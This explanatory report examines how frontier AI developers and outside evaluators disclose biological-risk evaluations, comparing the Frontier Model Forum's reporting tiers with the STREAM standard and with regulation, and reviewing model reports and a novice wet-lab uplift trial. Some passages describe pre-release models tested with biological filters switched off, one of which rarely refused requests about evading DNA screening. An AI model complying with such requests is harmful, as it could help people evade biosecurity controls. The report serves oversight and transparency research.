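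The duty to explain redactions partly solves the problem of missing items, because it lets readers tell whether something was withheld to protect a trade secret or public safety. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the law covered the invented developer, publishing the score of 38% without mentioning the refusals could be illegal. Large developers must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

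In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, signatories report their risk assessments and safeguards to the AI Office, which must follow the Act's confidentiality rules. The public may receive only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Developers may remove anything from it that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information and access to models were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. A European regulator can therefore require developers to share material that the Forum's guidance only allows them to share.

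The US government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. In July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) described negotiations over voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, which built on an executive order President Trump had issued in June. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI later signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the commitment as a path towards self-regulation.

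In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared developers' own promises to notify governments. Anthropic had committed to telling the US government if a model needed protection above the company's second level. Google DeepMind aimed to share information about models that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI or Meta.

### What outside evaluators can see

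Outside evaluators depend on agreements with developers for access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators often receive limited access to models, little technical information and too little time. Two outside groups, for example, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from querying the model to examining its internal workings with comprehensive information about how the developer built it.

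Short access can still produce useful results. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The more recent version scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every expert who had taken it. But SecureBio didn't systematically test whether users could get around the safeguards, which is a serious gap for a model with such a high score. As a result, it remained uncertain how well the safeguards would withstand a highly motivated user.

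The agreements also affect what the public learns. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that xAI gave outside evaluators more than five weeks with a version of its model without safety training or filters. The evaluators could publish independently, but only after xAI had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. SecureBio's terms let developers request redactions only for confidential business information. An evaluator that wants to be able to publish unwelcome findings therefore needs to settle the redaction terms before it starts testing.

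## How the brief was received and how published reports compare with it

Few people have commented directly on the Forum's reporting tiers. The brief is mainly cited in other work on AI evaluations, so the evidence on its reception comes from that work and from what developers and evaluators have since published. The group of people writing on the subject is also small. Luca Righetti, for instance, co-wrote three works: a reporting standard that cites the brief, a comparison of model reports with that standard, and the paper on a laboratory trial that the Forum funded. Agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent authors would be.

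In the brief, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that regular review and updates would help keep the guidance effective as evaluation methods changed. Eighteen months later, in September 2026, the Forum still listed only the original version, and it appears not to have published a revision. In the meantime, it published other briefs on biology, covering risk thresholds, safeguards and, in July 2026, AI agents that use biological tools. In the July brief, the Forum warns that agents and tools together may have capabilities that testers miss when they evaluate each alone. Tests of such combinations produce a lot of detail about tools and scaffolding, and the reporting tiers are least clear about this kind of detail, so there is a good case for updating the tiers.

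### The STREAM standard

The brief's clearest documented use is in STREAM, a reporting standard published in August 2025. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and frontier AI companies to develop it. STREAM has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, and a model report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The score measures only how much the developer discloses, so a report on a dangerous model or a badly designed test can still get full marks.

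McCaslin and colleagues cite the brief when they warn that some details could help malicious users, rule out demands for hazardous or proprietary information, and recommend redacting example questions. They share the Forum's concern about hazards but reverse its default on disclosure. Under STREAM, a developer that leaves out a required detail loses marks unless an independent party has seen it.

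| Item | The Forum's brief | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | One, with hazardous details redacted | One with a sample answer, redacted if necessary; for full marks, a statement of how representative it is |
| Threat model | Full version for trusted networks only | The type of attacker, the route of misuse and the AI capabilities of concern; for full marks, why the test is a suitable measure |
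| Elicitation | Details for trusted networks; perhaps hours spent and general principles in public | Prompting, sampling, tools and scaffolding; for full marks, a detailed account that includes any fine-tuning data and the limits on computing time |

The brief and STREAM nearly agree on example questions, but STREAM has an extra requirement that helps readers tell whether a harmless sample misrepresents the test. One of STREAM's invented examples blacks out the pathogen, the gene and about 600 words of laboratory steps. Readers can still see that the model had to write a long technical procedure and that the question was about average in difficulty for the test.

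The rules on threat models are mostly compatible, though they appear to conflict. The sample text in STREAM describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom laboratory technique is a major obstacle. A developer could publish this description while keeping the steps of the attack within a trusted network. However, the Forum doesn't define "fully specified", so a cautious developer might also withhold the description of the attacker.

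McCaslin and colleagues disagree with the Forum about elicitation, which they want developers to describe publicly in detail. In STREAM, they also ask developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, whether they decided this in advance, and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation. The Forum reserves detailed interpretation for trusted networks, but an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a developer would have worried about a score above 60%, so this part of STREAM seems safe to adopt.

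### Attestation for withheld evidence

STREAM's main addition to the Forum's approach is third-party attestation. A developer that considers a detail too sensitive to publish gives it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute. The developer confirms this in the model report, which includes a statement from that body about the material. For the invented benchmark of 200 questions, an institute might state that it had read every question, that the model had web search and five attempts at each, and that it considered this effort adequate. The public would learn that the evidence existed and that an outsider had checked it, without seeing it.

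The Forum's brief has no such mechanism. Government agencies and trusted researchers may receive much of the same material under Tier 2, but the Forum doesn't ask anyone to tell the public that they have seen it. Attestation would therefore not require sharing it with anyone new. If every report carried a statement about withheld material, readers would also have less reason to treat a gap as a sign of danger.

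An attestation's usefulness depends on how carefully the third party reviewed the material. For methods of defeating safeguards, developers can satisfy STREAM by sharing the details with at least one third party, which may not assess them. The developer also chooses the third party. A good attestation would therefore specify what the third party examined, how long it had and whether it agreed with the developer's conclusion.

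### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues used STREAM in October 2025 to assess the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came from Forum members and appeared within four months of the brief, before STREAM existed. They were among the most detailed available. Two analysts independently scored most of the benchmarks, though only one did the initial scoring for Gemini. All three authors then settled disagreements and invited the companies' safety teams to challenge the results.

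At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria in the overall tally, and reports only partly met another eight. No report met the other seven. Individual reports met fewer criteria than the reports did combined. The best-documented benchmark in the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met five of 19.

None of the reports contained an example question, although the Forum recommends publishing one. The companies had never pledged to follow the brief. The result is partly due to a strict rule in STREAM, which counts only what is in the model report itself. Readers could often find questions from a published benchmark in its original paper, but for private tests the model report may be the only source. OpenAI had shown that redaction was practical by publishing a redacted example in a 2024 study of biological threats.

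The reports also omitted full details of elicitation, which is consistent with the brief, and the Gemini report omitted human baselines. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. These scores considerably change how the results can be interpreted, so human baselines belong in Tier 1.

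Small differences in method can matter just as much. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single correct answer. It reported that both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 did better than o1, scoring 44% to 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it.

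Three reports from one spring are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time.

### Do hazards explain the gaps?

Ho and Berg (2025) doubted that AI labs' biorisk evaluations actually measure the risk. Their article for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, looked at eight developers and found many evaluations so opaque that readers had to take the results on trust. Anthropic, for example, had run a trial to test whether its model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. One threshold for concern was apparently five times the score of people who had only the internet. That group scored 25%, which would put the threshold at 125%. This makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores.

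The security case for some of this secrecy is strong. A marking scheme for such a trial lists what a good plan contains, so publishing it could give attackers a checklist. Ho and Berg accept that developers face difficult trade-offs, but argue that avoiding information hazards is unlikely to fully explain the omissions, because developers also leave out details that seem harmless, such as the range of possible scores and who did the red-teaming. They point out that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, since an alarming result brings extra safety work.

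Much of what Ho and Berg found missing belongs in the Forum's public tier, including the participants' expertise and how evaluators calculated the results. Their criticism is therefore mostly about what developers publish, and a developer that followed the brief closely would address much of it.

They nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the available evidence couldn't rule out serious risk. Outsiders can support a precaution on thin evidence, but they would need much more detail to accept a claim that a model was safe. This supports the view of some of the Forum's experts that claims that a model lacks a capability call for greater transparency.

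### Reports from late 2026

More recent reporting includes some of the detail that was missing in 2025. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several new tests. In one, the model must predict which biological hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another measures whether the model can develop new methods in computational biology, with separate grades for accuracy and novelty. In a third, by Sequitur Research, the model works through a simulated laboratory procedure that involves modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms.

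Of the details in Tier 1, these descriptions give the research question, the field, an outline of the method and the model's name. OpenAI also states the number of experimental results in the prediction test, which the Forum doesn't explicitly request. Using harmless stand-in organisms is a sensible way to describe a task without redacting it. But these tests measure broad scientific ability and are easier to describe than a test of knowledge about weapons, so OpenAI's openness about them is weak evidence of how much a developer would reveal about its most sensitive evaluations.

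Comparing developers remains difficult because their methods, baselines and reporting formats still differ, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. The Forum's tiers wouldn't fix this even if everyone followed them, because they specify which kinds of information to publish but not a common format. Two developers could each publish every Tier 1 item and still leave readers unable to tell whose model was more capable.

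Independent evaluators can fill some of the gaps. SecureBio's principles, published in 2026, do not allow developers to redact its results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio does withhold hazardous material. To identify it, SecureBio uses an existing set of requests that models should refuse, consults academics, civil society and governments, or does both. It tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions, who funded the assessment, and whether its access to the model was adequate.

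SecureBio's statement about its redactions adds something valuable to what the Forum recommends. Readers who know that a report omits a virus's name, and that this doesn't affect the conclusion, have little reason to speculate about the omission. However, SecureBio is assessing its own redactions, so readers still have to trust SecureBio's judgement.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how an evaluator can disclose a weakness responsibly. SecureBio received access on 26 October and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model had rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio named the model and published the finding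 on 2 December, about two weeks after the model's release and little more than five weeks after receiving access. This fits the Forum's rule that evaluators should wait for a fix.

### The wet-laboratory trial

The trial of laboratory novices that the Forum funded with Sentinel Bio illustrates the Forum's own approach to uplift studies. The trial ended in August 2025, and an expert board reviewed it before publication, as the Forum had promised. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results openly in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

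The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to AI models as well as the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks similar to those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial therefore provided no significant evidence that AI helped people complete all three (P = 0.759). Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that this surprised many experts who had expected a larger effect.

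Hong and colleagues report numerical success criteria for every task, the number of people in each group who reached each step, and examples of the AI's mistakes, such as suggesting incorrect DNA sequences. They also published their analysis code. The data section links to the pre-registration and the analysis plan, but not to the participants' chat logs, search histories or laboratory notebooks. Hong and colleagues don't explain why, but the reason could be privacy or security. They had no step-by-step protocols to withhold, because participants had to find their own.

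This is far more than the brief seems to allow. Even if the brief restricts only the detailed methods of uplift studies, the paper includes many of them. The rule about results doesn't explain the difference either. In-depth methods have no asterisk in the Forum's table, so a reassuring result shouldn't be enough to make them public. The reviewers most likely judged this particular study to be safe, because the virus was harmless and the researchers had deliberately kept the tasks from forming one continuous procedure.

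The reviewers were not entirely independent of the funders, because the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The paper lists Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, among the board's ten members. Hong and colleagues don't say whether the board asked for any cuts.

Publishing the methods made the result much easier to interpret. A one-line public summary of "no significant uplift" would have been accurate but too reassuring. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis pooling all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

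The trial is weaker evidence of what the Forum would do with an alarming result. If 30 of the 77 people with AI had completed the core tasks, the board would have faced a much harder decision. Keeping the study private would have been awkward because the Forum had already announced the trial and the researchers had pre-registered it, so people would have noticed a long silence and guessed the reason.
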